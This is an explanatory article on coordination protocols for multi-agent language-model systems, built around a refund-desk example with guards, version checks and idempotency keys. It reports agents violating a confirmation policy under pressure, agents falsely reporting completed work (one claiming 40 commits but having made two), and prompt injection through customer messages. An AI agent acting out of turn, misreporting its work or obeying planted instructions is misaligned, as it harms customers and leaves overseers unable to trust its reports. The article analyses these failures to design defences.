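# Deterministic coordination layers and model-directed coordination in systems of language-model agents

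## What does it mean for code or for a model to coordinate agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three parts: the model, the tools it may use (functions that look up an order, send an email or move money) and the instructions for how it should behave. Engineers call the software that joins these parts the harness. The model writes a request such as "look up order 1182", and the harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's context, the text it reads before writing again. The cycle repeats until the task ends. According to *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), a paper on using agents to design protocols for networked computers, a model on its own can only produce text,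 but inside an agent it proposes actions that the harness makes executable. Even a single agent therefore divides the work between model and code, and *AECP* (2026), a paper on coding agents, divides it in the same way.

A multi-agent system puts several such agents, each with its own context, to work on one job. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* (January 2026) gives three reasons to use one. First, separate contexts keep irrelevant material away from an agent. For example, a support agent diagnosing a fault does not need 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history if a lookup agent can give it a summary of 50 to 100. Second, several agents can search in parallel. Third, each agent can specialise, with a short list of tools and instructions that do not conflict. But Anthropic also reports that its multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens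 as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and that some teams spent months on elaborate designs before finding that better prompting of one agent gave the same results. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises builders to start with one agent and add specialists only where they clearly help, for instance by keeping a capability or a policy separate from the rest.

Separate contexts create a new problem, because no agent sees the whole job. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare teams of agents with networks of computers in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. In both, members hold only local information, learn the rest through messages, work at the same time and sometimes fail. The researchers note that the comparison is limited, because computers exchange packets in a fixed format, while agents exchange natural language, which the receiver has to interpret.

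A coordination protocol is the set of rules that determines, for a group of agents, whose turn it is, who may use a shared resource such as a file or an account, whose decision counts, and when the work is over. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) add to this list the form of each agent's inputs and outputs, the way to combine several answers into one, and the response to an agent that times out, returns malformed output or keeps disagreeing. They observe that builders usually leave that last item implicit. They also note that two systems can have identical communication links and still differ in who makes the final decision.

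### A refund desk with three rules

Consider a shop that handles refunds with three agents. Intake reads the customer's message and opens a request. Reviewer compares the request with the purchase record and the refund policy, then approves an amount or refuses. Payer moves the money. A human supervisor takes the cases that the agents cannot settle. The split has a purpose beyond tidiness, since Intake reads text from strangers and holds no payment tool. The shop sets three rules:

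1. No payment goes out without an approval of that order and that amount.
2. An order receives at most one payment.
3. Every request ends in payment, refusal or escalation to the supervisor.

Rules 1 and 2 are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and rule 3 is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction precise. It treats an execution of a system as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that stops repeats its last state, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once Payer has paid an order twice, for example, no later step can repair the violation, and the log shows the exact step at which it occurred. A property is a liveness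 property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A request that has gone unanswered for a month may still be answered tomorrow, so no finite log can prove that rule 3 has been violated.

Rule 3 sets no deadline. Rewording it as "Every request ends within two days" would make it a safety property, because a request still open after two days would violate it.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which is why a specification with only one of the two is easy to satisfy in a useless way. As the software newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, a refund desk that never pays anyone follows rules 1 and 2. Code in a coordinator can uphold a safety property by refusing a step, but it can't uphold a liveness property that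 way, because refusing a step doesn't make an agent produce an answer.

Deadlock and livelock can both break rule 3. In a deadlock, no agent can act, as when Reviewer waits for Intake to supply the amount while Intake waits for Reviewer to ask for it. In a livelock, the agents keep acting without making progress, as when Reviewer returns a request for clarification and Intake repeatedly sends it back unchanged. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, since a deadlock is a definite state that can be identified when it occurs. A livelock can't be identified at any single moment.

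### Four positions between conversation and code

Designs for a desk like this one lie along a spectrum. At one end, the agents share only a chat. They work out in words who does what, and an approval exists only as a sentence. If Reviewer writes "this one looks fine to me" and Payer treats that as approval, Payer sends the money. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, built a runtime of this kind to compare with three others. Its agents had a chat room but no locks (which let only one agent at a time use a shared thing), no declared message channels and no state machine (a list of states and the permitted moves between them).

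A builder who wants more order can write the protocol into the agents' prompts. OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents* uses the term "routine" for a list of steps in natural language, together with the tools for them. When Google announced version 2.0 of its Agent Development Kit, it showed a single refund agent built this way. The prompt listed five steps to follow "strictly": check the purchase history, check the policy, issue the refund if the customer is eligible, send an email, and close the ticket. The model could call any of the five tools at any time, so the order of the steps depended entirely on whether it followed the prompt. Google suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an agent asked to run a standard process 100 times might do exactly the right thing 95 times.

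In the monitored design, which is further along, agents still act for themselves, but code rejects coordination operations outside a declared set. Xia and colleagues declare in advance which agent may send messages to which, under which labels, and which locks exist. At the refund desk, the label "approved" would be allowed only on messages from Reviewer to Payer, so the monitor would reject an "approved" from Intake. The monitor does not check the order of steps, which still depends on the prompts, and it does not constrain domain tools, the tools that do the actual work. If payment is a domain tool, the monitor would let Payer call it before any approval had arrived. Enforcing Rule 1 therefore requires another check before the payment tool runs.

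In a mediated design, code performs every coordination operation on the agents' behalf. Payer takes no locks and sends no messages. It receives a job and returns a result, which the code passes on. According to Xia and colleagues, this design makes it impossible to violate the lock and channel rules. Google's remedy for its refund agent goes further. A graph in code runs the whole process and uses the model only to judge eligibility and to draft and send the confirmation email. When Xia and colleagues ran all four designs on the same 48 tasks, the mediated design deadlocked least and the monitored design finished the most work.

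Many real systems fall between these points. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that, at each turn, offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. The library controls the order of steps and the use of domain tools, which the TraceFix monitor does not, but the model still makes each tool call. A builder can also separate the choice of which agent acts from the decision about what happens to its proposal, a distinction the scale doesn't show. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) assigns these to two functions, the first of which also obtains the proposal. A model could therefore choose whether Reviewer or the supervisor looks at a request next, while code alone determines whether a payment goes through.

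### Who writes the protocol, and who enforces it

The four positions differ in who enforces the protocol, which is a separate question from who writes it. The phrase "the model coordinates the agents" does not distinguish between the two.

A developer wrote Google's refund graph, and code enforces it. A developer also writes an OpenAI routine, but its steps are followed only if the model complies. In a free conversation, the agents make up the rules as they go and enforce them themselves. In TraceFix, a model writes the protocol and code enforces part of it. Claude Opus 4.6 started from a plain-language description of a task and drafted the list of agents, locks and channels, then a step-by-step program for each agent. A model checker, a tool that searches every reachable state within set bounds, looked for errors, and the model repaired its draft until the checker found none. The agents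 then ran on the smaller models gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, and code held them to the declared channels, locks and labels. *The End of Consensus Research?* also applies models to writing protocols, with the aim of having agents discover new consensus protocols, the rules by which separate computers agree on one value.

The two roles fail in different ways. Code enforces a bad protocol as consistently as a good one, whoever wrote it, while a model may skip a step of even an excellent protocol. Code can also restrain the protocol's writer, as Concordat shows with a refund agent. In Sikaroudi's example, a developer defines a faster variant of the protocol with an `instant_refund` action. The library rejects the variant as soon as it is defined, because the original protocol reaches "refunded" only after an identity check, a proposed amount and a human approval. This limit matters most where agents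 may change the protocol while they work, because without it Payer could rewrite the rules meant to constrain it.

### What "deterministic" covers

A deterministic coordination layer is ordinary code that holds the protocol's state and always gives the same decision for the same state and proposal. A proposal is an action that a model requests and that has no effect until code accepts it. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write the idea as *s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ, *x*ₖ), where the state *s*ₖ and the input *x*ₖ together determine the next state. The inputs must include everything the code reads. If the code rejects refunds after 30 days, for example, its inputs must include the date. The function for handling proposals in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* accordingly takes a timestamp as an argument.

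This guarantee does not cover the model's output. Mandl and colleagues note that repeated calls can give different answers even under settings meant to prevent it, because of numerical effects and because servers batch requests in varying ways. Reviewer may approve a refund of 40 euros on Monday and refuse an identical request on Tuesday. The layer will handle both decisions by the same rule, but it does not make Reviewer consistent, so one customer will get money that the other did not. Mandl and colleagues therefore ask which differences affect later steps. Two reviews that give different reasons but approve the same order and amount are equivalent for Payer, while an approval and a refusal are not.

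Deterministic code can still be wrong. In Google's refund graph, a line of code sends the request to payment if the letters "true" occur anywhere in the model's reply. The prompt asks for exactly "true" or "false", but a reply such as "it is not true that this customer qualifies" would lead to a refund every time. Concordat's test for consent in an airline setting would similarly accept "yes, but not that one", as Sikaroudi acknowledges. A customer whose message tricks the model into answering "true" would also get a refund, because the graph contains a path from "eligible" to payment. Google's argument that a manipulated model cannot trigger unauthorised actions, because the graph contains no path to them, therefore holds only for actions outside the graph.

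*LLM-as-Code* (2026) holds that code should, on principle, handle all control flow, including loops, branches, sequencing and error handling, and leave language understanding, summaries and judgement calls to models. Its central argument is that a loop written in code is guaranteed to run *n* times, while sampling from a model cannot guarantee this. That is right, but it does not show that a model will miscount often enough to matter in a given job, and a builder can accept a small error rate where a missed step does little harm. At the refund desk the division is fairly clear, since code can look up whether this order has an approval, and a model can judge whether a torn seam counts as a defect.

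### How agents depart from the protocol

A departure is any failure of an agent to follow the protocol, whatever the cause. Seven kinds of departure cover most of what can go wrong at the refund desk.

| Departure | Example | Rule at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Payer stops after the bank accepts a payment and before the record shows it | 2, if a restart pays again; 3, if nothing restarts |
| Silence | Reviewer never answers | 3 |
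| Malformed message | Reviewer writes "approve the jacket one", with no order number or amount | 1, if Payer guesses; 3, if the request stalls |
| Action out of turn | Payer pays before Reviewer decides | 1 |
| Stale information | Two copies of Payer both read "unpaid" and both pay | 2 |
| False report | Payer reports a payment that failed | 3 |
| Hostile intent | A customer's message contains an order to pay, and Intake relays it as an approval | Any |

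Several of these failures are already documented. Mieczkowski and colleagues list agents that stall, fail to respond, act on stale information or overwrite each other's work, and they cite earlier research in which agents reported a task complete after it had failed. Google describes a milder and perhaps more common kind of false report, in which the agent dismisses an error as irrelevant and moves on. *AECP* takes a distinction from the CooperBench benchmark between two failures that checking the form of messages does not catch. In the first, agents never share the facts that a joint decision needs. In the second, the message arrives but the work still diverges, because one agent ignores a plan that its partner announced, or promises a change and never makes it.

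Sikaroudi's experiment shows how easily an agent can act out of turn. The airline policy in the test requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. When simulated customers pushed back at the first request for confirmation with words such as "just do it and stop asking", a standard agent on GPT-4.1 made changes without the "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks, and one on Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 task-runs. With cooperative customers, the Haiku agent had made every change directly after a "yes". The pressure was artificial and the test covered one domain with few trials, so these rates are weak evidence about real call centres. The experiment is better evidence that checking only results can miss out-of-turn actions. In 8 of the 13 tasks where the Haiku agent broke the rule in its first run under pressure, the benchmark still gave full marks because the bookings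 ended up as the task specified.

Hostile intent differs from the other departures more in aim than in form. A request to pay order 1182 has the same fields whether Payer misread a message or an attacker planted the request. Mistakes fall more or less at random, whereas an attacker looks for a gap and uses it repeatedly. In computer science, a Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things. A guarantee that holds when Payer is Byzantine also holds when Payer is confused, silent or crashed. But the guarantee covers only what passes through the coordination layer. If Intake and Payer share a mailbox that the layer does not control, a planted instruction can reach Payer through this side channel without passing through code that could refuse it.

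## How does a deterministic layer turn a model's proposal into an action?

The layer at the refund desk decides whether a request such as "pay order 1182" takes effect. To do this, it keeps a record of each refund's current status and a list of the steps allowed from that status. In the version below, Payer's model no longer has a tool that moves money. It can only submit a proposal, and the payment code, which is ordinary code separate from the model, calls the bank.

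| State | Proposal | Who may make it | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | Match to an order | Intake | The order belongs to the signed-in customer | Verified |
| Verified | Approve an amount | Reviewer | The amount is no more than the customer paid | Approved |
| Verified | Refuse | Reviewer | The refusal cites a rule in the refund policy | Refused |
| Approved | Pay | Payer | Order and amount match the approval, and no payment is open or complete | Approved, payment open |
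| Approved, payment open | Record a receipt | Payment code | The bank's receipt matches the open payment | Paid |
| Approved, payment open | Report trouble | Payment code | The bank has declined, or has not answered within a set time | Escalated |
| Received, Verified, or Approved with no payment open | Escalate | Any agent, or a timer | None | Escalated |
| Escalated | Approve or refuse | Supervisor | As for Reviewer | Approved or Refused |

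The layer rejects any proposal that matches no row. No row leads out of Paid or Refused, so no later message can reopen a refund in either state. The timer advances a request when an agent does not respond. If the bank has not answered, the payment stays recorded as open, and nobody can start another until the supervisor has found out what happened.

In this table the supervisor's decisions have to pass the same guards as Reviewer's, but designers disagree about whether they should. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) specifies an architecture in which a human may authorise a new action or change a rule, but human approval does not make a failed guard condition true, and the action has to go through the guard again. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* gives the human full authority,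 even to make a change that breaks the system's rules, as long as the decision is logged in the standard format. The difference matters when a rule is wrong for a particular case, for instance when the shop owes a customer more than the price of the goods. Under the stricter design the shop must first change the rule, which is slower but keeps the rule and the record in agreement.

### One proposal, from message to payment

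Suppose Reviewer has approved 40 euros for order 1182. The order's record is now at version 7, and the layer raises the version number by one at every change. Payer's model writes a proposal with four fields: `action: pay`, `order: 1182`, `amount: 40.00` and `version: 7`.

The layer first establishes who sent the proposal. The harness called Payer's model, so it attaches Payer's name to the output itself. If the layer took the sender's name from the message, a customer could plant a line that made Intake sign as Reviewer. This check is easy to leave out. In the formal model of *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, the typing rules accept any pairing of a role with an action, including actions the role has no right to propose. The formal model relies on the function that calls each agent to return only that agent's own kind of action, and the function that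 decides on proposals never receives the role. To enforce "only Reviewer may approve" as a guard, a builder would therefore have to include the sender in the action or the record.

Next, code checks the message against a typed schema, which defines the fields and value types the message must have. "Approve the jacket one" fails this check. The schema that Nasiri and colleagues propose has fields for the type of action, the agents involved, the arguments and references to evidence. It also allows a natural-language sentence, which is kept separate from the part that determines the state change.

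The guard then looks up order 1182. It finds the state Approved, an approved amount of 40 euros and no open or completed payment, so the proposal passes. The guard has to read the record itself because a model in a long task often works from a summary, which may omit a fact the guard needs. Nasiri and colleagues give their model a summary but have the guard check the exact state for this reason.

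Another process may change the record after the guard has read it, so the layer writes only if the version is still 7. If it is, a single indivisible write, called the commit, opens a payment of 40 euros, raises the version to 8 and appends an entry to the log. Because the commit happens completely or not at all, the log cannot miss a change that took effect. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, every decision produces exactly one log entry, and the entry for a rejection includes the name of the first rule that failed and the message that the rule returned. Such a log also records what agents tried but were not allowed to do. A run of rejected payments from Payer would be worth investigating, whether the cause is confusion or an attack.

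The payment code calls the bank only after the commit, and it moves the order to Paid only when the receipt arrives. Payer's model has no part in this step. Payer may still write that the money has gone out, but a false report, one of the departures listed earlier, does not change the record.

Finally, the layer replies to Payer's model. A bare "denied" gives the model no reason to do anything different next time. Nasiri and colleagues want the guard to return its yes or no with the condition that failed, the relevant facts from the record and a machine-readable label such as PROTOCOL-COMPLIANCE. They also hope to train models on these labels, but they describe this as a hypothesis to test in experiments.

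Sending the agent a fresh copy of the state after each action, as the Gatekeeper Protocol does, may also help. In *The Gatekeeper Knows Enough*, Abebayew (2025) tested the protocol on three programming tasks with seven models. Agents using it acted on a false belief about the system an average of 0.8 times per run, compared with 3.4 times for agents in an ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls. The protocol also gave agents a compressed map of the system, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the fresh state.

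### What a typed schema lets through

A schema check catches errors of form, such as a missing order number, an amount of "forty or so" or an action that does not exist, but it cannot establish whether a well-formed value is true.

*Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* (Mui) describes a test of an early refund agent at Salesforce. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared the refund. A schema with an `identity_verified` field would not have helped, because the model could have filled in "true". Salesforce instead moved the decision from the model to a verification function, which must return success before the workflow continues. Nothing in the conversation can substitute for that result.

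Google's more structured variant of its refund graph partly fixes the loose test for "true". The agent that judges the complaint returns a field `is_eligible` and a reason such as "item defective within 30 days", so code can read the field instead of searching a sentence for the word. But if the model wrongly sets the field to true, the refund still goes out.

The example reason contains two kinds of claim. Code can check "within 30 days" by comparing dates from the purchase record, so the guard should do this, and a well-designed schema would leave the claim out of the model's proposal. "Defective" is a judgement that is not recorded in any database. For this claim, the layer can cap the amount or send expensive cases to the supervisor, which limits the cost of a wrong judgement but does not make the judgement more accurate.

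### Two payments with the same version

Suppose the desk runs two copies of Payer, and both read order 1182 at version 7 and propose the payment. Both proposals have a genuine sender and the correct form, and both pass the guard if it reads the record before either commits.

The version check stops the double payment. The first write to arrive matches version 7, opens the payment and moves the record to version 8. The second write also requires version 7, so it fails. The layer can then reject the second proposal or run the guard on it again, and the guard would block it because version 8 already has an open payment, so the bank receives one call either way.

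This works only because the guard and the commit refer to the same version. If the guard read version 7 and the commit accepted whatever version was current, the finding "no payment is open" could be out of date by the time of the commit. Nasiri and colleagues require any implementation of their design either to run the check and the write as one uninterrupted sequence or to check again whenever the version has changed. Their proofs do not cover this requirement.

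The version also has to cover everything that the guard reads. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* describes two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars. One may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but together they exceed it by 5,000. Each agent changes only its own spending, so if each agent's record had its own version number, both numbers would match and both commits would succeed. Database researchers call this write skew.

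The refund desk would have the same problem if it kept one version number per order but set a daily refund limit for the whole shop. Two payments on different orders could each pass the guard and together exceed the limit. The daily total therefore needs its own version number, which both commits must check and increment. The architecture in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* avoids this by processing proposals one at a time and checking each against the full state. This adds little delay when a check takes milliseconds, but locks and waiting are harder to handle when tasks are long.

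The architecture was a response to this kind of problem in medical billing. Arizona's Medicaid programme covers up to three definitive drug tests in 90 days for a patient with more than 90 days of abstinence, but only one in seven days for a patient who has recently relapsed. In the paper's example, a patient takes a definitive test on 23 March. On 26 March a quicker test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a second definitive test that day. A billing agent that still held the old abstinence figure would apply the rule correctly to outdated information, and would count the new test as covered even though the relapse had put the patient under the seven-day limit.

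### A crash between the commit and the payment

The version check protects the shop's own record but not the bank's ledger. Suppose the layer commits the open payment and the machine then stops, just before or just after the payment code calls the bank. When the machine restarts, the record shows an open payment and no receipt, whether the bank paid or never received the request. If the code calls the bank again, the customer may receive 80 euros, which breaks rule 2. If it does not, the customer may receive nothing.

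Calling the bank before writing the record would be worse, because a crash in between would leave no record of the payment and the next proposal from Payer would pass the guard.

The solution combines a durable record of intent with an idempotency key, a token that makes a repeated request harmless. Before any call goes out, the commit saves to disk a record of what the payment code is about to pay and to whom. The payment code sends the key with the call, and the bank stores it with the result. If another call arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. After a restart, the payment code repeats the call for each open payment with its saved key. If the payment had already gone through, the bank returns the existing receipt. Otherwise, it makes the payment and returns a new receipt.

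The layer has to create the key during the commit and save it with the intent. If the payment code made a new key for every call, the bank would treat a retry as a new payment. The same could happen if the model wrote the key, since it might write a different one after the restart. For order 1182, the layer could combine the order number with the version at which the payment opened, giving `1182-8`. Every retry of this payment uses the same key. If the bank declines the payment and the supervisor approves another, the new payment gets a new key.

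This works only if the bank supports such keys and remembers them for longer than the desk's longest outage. Nasiri and colleagues therefore also allow a compensating action, which undoes an effect afterwards, such as reversing a duplicate payment. A reversal comes too late to satisfy rule 2 as the shop wrote it, because rule 2 is a safety property. A shop that relies on reversals should reword the rule, for example to "No customer keeps a duplicate payment for more than a day". A duplicate confirmation email does so little harm that the desk can probably send confirmations without a key.

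Abebayew's formula for the Gatekeeper Protocol shows where the layer's authority stops:

*L*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*L*ₜ, *L*′ₜ) if IsValid(*L*′ₜ, *L*ₜ), and *L*ₜ₊₁ = *L*ₜ otherwise.

Here *L*ₜ is the current state, *L*′ₜ is the same state with the agent's request written into it, and Φ is the code that carries out the request. Abebayew concludes that any invalid or failed action leaves the state unchanged. This is right for an invalid action, because Φ never runs. But if Φ reaches outside the system, the unchanged state can be wrong after a failed action. For example, a call to the bank that timed out may still have moved the money, and the state would not record the transfer.

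### Who proposes, and what becomes of the proposal

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* writes its two functions, one for choosing who proposes and one for deciding on the proposal, as follows:

π(*s*, Π, ω) = (*r*, *a*)

κ(*s*, *a*, *t*, ω) = *s*′

The state *s* holds the shared record, the log and a queue of cases for a human. Π is the set of agents, one for each role. The sequence ω contains everything the state does not determine: each model's response, each reading of the clock, and the order in which simultaneous requests arrive. The function π picks a role *r*, shows the agent in that role its part of the record, and obtains an action *a*. The function κ takes the action and a timestamp *t* and returns the next state.

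In the paper's architecture, κ computes a candidate, the record as it would stand after the action. It then runs the system's rules on the candidate in a fixed order and stops at the first one that does not pass. That rule either rejects the proposal or escalates it by adding it to the human's queue, and the record stays unchanged. If every rule passes, the candidate becomes the new record.

These rules test the result of a move, whereas the guards in the refund table test the move itself. Written as a rule about results, rule 1 would be "Every payment on record has an approval on record for the same order and amount." The candidate would fail this rule if a faulty `approve` routine also opened a payment for the wrong amount, a bug that a guard would miss. But a rule that tests only the result can't enforce "A refused request is never approved later" unless the record keeps the earlier refusal.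 A builder can use both kinds of check.

The definition of κ includes ω, so κ could in principle consult a model as a judge, and the paper notes that other architectures might do this. The paper's own κ reads nothing from ω, which makes the layer deterministic.

A model could run π without weakening rules 1 and 2, because κ checks every proposal the same way, however π chose the agent. Rule 3 depends on π, because a scheduler that never calls Reviewer leaves every request waiting for the timer. The paper also proves results from these definitions in an appendix. Its author reports that a model wrote about 90% of that appendix and that he corrected errors in earlier versions of some proofs, so the proofs are worth checking independently.

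### How much the model may choose

Working systems divide π and κ between code and models in different ways. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs an agent through a state machine. In each state, code lists the open transitions, and either a fixed rule or a model picks one from that list. At the refund desk, a model handling a request in Verified would choose between approving, refusing and escalating. Where only one transition is open, SHERPA takes it without calling a model. Once Reviewer has approved an amount, payment is the only ordinary next step and code can copy the amount from the approval, so Payer may not need a model.

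In SHERPA, a guard can be a logical expression or a named routine, and that routine may call a model. If it does, the decision goes back to a model, even though the state diagram looks the same.

Chen and colleagues tested SHERPA on code generation, on naming the classes in a software design and on answering questions about a described scene, with five models for each task. SHERPA beat direct prompting in 12 of 15 cases, tied in one and lost slightly in two, both with GPT-4o. The gain was largest for class names, averaging 6.58 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the established method people use for that task. Smaller models gained more consistently than larger ones. The results are weak evidence about current models because the models tested date from 2024. The test measured the quality of one agent's answers, so it provides no evidence about whether several agents keep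 to a protocol.

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces conversation between pairs of Minecraft agents with a checked exchange of commitments. Each agent has information its partner needs. In one task, the first agent is shown an order for a crafting table, and the second is shown which of them is supposed to build it. An agent's proposal lists, in a compact formal language, the steps it will take and the steps it asks its partner to take. Code checks that the two halves match in item and quantity, name the right actors and don't leave the agents waiting on each other. If the proposal passes, the code records a commitment for each agent. The sender must deliver the goods, and once the code detects them in the partner's inventory, the partner must do the rest of the work. In tests where the partner's private information conflicted with the request, a fixed rule produced a refusal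 or a counter-proposal.

Small models trained for these tasks completed all 128 of them in the compact language, in JSON, and in a controlled free-form dialogue. The median time to a commitment was 2.27 seconds in the compact language, 7.07 seconds in JSON with the same fields, and 7.13 seconds in dialogue. JSON was about as slow as dialogue because the models had to write about as many tokens, so the time savings came almost entirely from shorter messages rather than from structure.

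Zhu and colleagues also ran a set of tests in which models had to work out the assignment from a written description. Of the 2,198 tasks that failed after the agents had formed a commitment, 2,181 were cases where the agents had faithfully carried out the wrong assignment. In the refund example, the Reviewer would approve the wrong claim and the Payer would pay it exactly as approved. GenCoord's tests covered only two agents, in unchanging worlds where messages always arrived, so they don't show how well the commitments work when a message is lost.

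Bernstein, a tool for running many coding agents at once, does not use a model for scheduling. Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration* describes a Python loop that fetches open tasks, groups them by role, starts a short-lived agent on the most urgent batch and retries stalled tasks. Each task moves through the states open, claimed, in progress, done and closed. When an agent reports that it has finished, code checks that the file exists and the tests pass, and returns the task to the queue if either check fails. These checks can miss unmet requirements that the tests don't cover. Bernstein can optionally use models to split a goal into tasks, review finished code and give a second opinion on high-stakes changes.

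The project's developers trace the design to a predecessor in which a model managed twelve agents. By their account, the manager repeatedly stopped assigning work over about 47 hours, and only about three of the agents did anything useful. One agent claimed 40 code commits but had made two. The developers call this an anecdote and have published no data, and it can't show whether a better prompt or a newer model would have avoided these problems. They also acknowledge drawbacks to their approach. Someone has to remove the ambiguity from each task before it enters the queue, and if an agent discovers halfway through that the plan was wrong, the scheduler won't revise it, although a person or an agent can add new tasks.

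Commercial products have adopted the idea, including Google's Agent Development Kit, which offers graph workflows in version 2.0 for Python and Go. Developers can mix steps in code, steps that call a model and pauses for a human, and can write loops and retries as ordinary Python. The refund graph shows the idea clearly, but Google gives little data to support it. The "95 times" out of 100 is illustrative. Google also reports that the graph used 2,265 tokens per run against 5,152 for the single agent, but labels this comparison illustrative too, because the test simulated the responses from the shop's systems. The graph doesn't remove the crash problem either. Issuing the refund is one step in the graph, so that step and the bank have to prevent a double payment.

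Salesforce's Agentforce gives π to a model and much of κ to code. According to Mui, a routing model with 8 to 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, picks the specialist agent for each request, often in about 50 milliseconds. Code gates then determine whether a high-stakes workflow may proceed. Mui is describing his own company's product and gives no accuracy figures, but the arrangement is sensible. If the router picks the wrong specialist, the customer loses some time, but the gate before a refund still applies.

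### Earlier systems

Researchers built layers of this kind long before language models could act as agents. *Law-governed interaction* (Minsky and Ungureanu, 2000) describes a mechanism for systems of programs that different organisations wrote with little or no knowledge of each other. An explicit set of rules, called the law, governs the messages the programs exchange, and the mechanism needs no control over the programs' code.

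Work on electronic institutions took a similar approach. An electronic institution is a set of roles and rules for a joint activity such as an auction, and an agent's message counts as an action only if the rules allow it at that point. Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2001) worked on specifying such rules formally in *On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions*. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) then presented *AMELI*, software that sits between the agents and enforces the rules of any institution a designer specifies. A language model can replace the programs by unknown authors that these designs allowed for, because the layer checks messages regardless of how the sender produced them.

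## How do models coordinate through prompts and conversation?

In model-directed coordination, a model reads the conversation so far and decides what should happen next, without a table of permitted moves. A developer can set up the refund desk this way with very little programming. The desk's three rules then hold only as far as the models follow their instructions, except where the developer adds limits in code.

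### Handoffs

A handoff passes control of a conversation from one agent to another. The *Handoffs* page of OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, describes a handoff as a tool call. If an intake agent may pass customers to a Refund Agent, the SDK adds a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent` to the tools the intake agent's model can use. When the model calls it, the Refund Agent takes over and receives the whole conversation history.

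A developer can attach code to this step. The handoff can require the model to fill in a typed field, such as a reason, and a filter can remove earlier tool calls from the history. A function can also turn the handoff on or off while the system runs. At the refund desk, such a function could act as a guard by offering the transfer to Payer only when the purchase record contains an approval. The kit lets the developer decide whether to add this guard.

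Microsoft uses the refund case in the documentation for its Agent Framework, a similar kit. A triage agent receives the customer's message, and three specialists handle refunds, orders and returns. When a customer writes that order 12345 arrived damaged and asks for a refund, the triage model should choose the refund specialist, whose model can then call `process_refund` with the order number. The specialist's only instruction is "You process refund requests.", and nothing checks the purchase record before the tool runs. This is a teaching example with a simulated payment, but a builder who copied it would have a refund desk that doesn't enforce rule 1.

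In the Python version of the framework, every agent can hand off to every other unless the developer lists the permitted handoffs. A stricter version of the sample lets only the returns agent pass a case to the refund agent. The refund desk could likewise let only Reviewer hand off to Payer, so that Intake could not skip the review. But this ensures only that Reviewer has control before Payer does. If Reviewer handed off the conversation to ask whether an earlier refund had gone out, Payer's model could misread the question as an instruction to pay.

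The framework can also require a human to approve every call to `process_refund`. In the sample, the approver sees the tool's name and its only argument, the order number, so the supervisor at the refund desk would have to look up the amount and notice if the same order came up twice.

The two kits differ in what the next agent can read. Microsoft's agents receive each other's messages and the customer's, but not each other's tool calls or results. Suppose the bank declines a payment and Payer writes that the money is on its way. Intake would see only Payer's message and have no evidence that it was false. Under OpenAI's default, the next agent also receives the tool result and could notice the contradiction, but its context is longer.

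A handoff also happens only if the model calls the tool. If the model writes an ordinary reply, Microsoft's workflow waits for the customer to answer. In an experimental mode, the workflow instead sends the agent an automatic message telling it to continue without the customer, and the developer can limit the number of these turns. When the agent reaches the limit, the workflow waits for a person again, so rule 3 holds only if someone is there to respond.

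### A manager that delegates

A manager model keeps control of the conversation and calls other agents as tools. OpenAI recommends this pattern when one agent should stay responsible for the final answer, and handoffs when a specialist should own the next reply. At the refund desk, the manager would send the request to Reviewer, receive "approve 40 euros", call Payer and then write to the customer.

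The manager chooses what each specialist reads. This keeps the specialists' contexts short, but the manager's summary can introduce errors. If the summary leaves out that the customer wore the jacket for a year, Reviewer may approve a claim that it would have refused after reading the full message.

The magentic pattern gives the manager more to do. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), the developer supplies a goal, a manager and a set of specialists. The manager's model writes a plan and assigns the first piece of work. After each round, it checks a progress ledger, which records how far the team has got, and makes the next assignment. If the team stops making progress, the manager can reset and write a new plan. In Microsoft's example, a research agent looks up figures and a coding agent does the calculations to compare the energy use of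 three neural networks.

Code limits this process. The example allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. These limits guarantee that the run stops, but it may stop before the work is finished. Microsoft also warns that nobody has tested how well its version performs outside the original Magentic-One design, which used four highly specialised agents on a specific set of tasks.

### Group chat and shared notes

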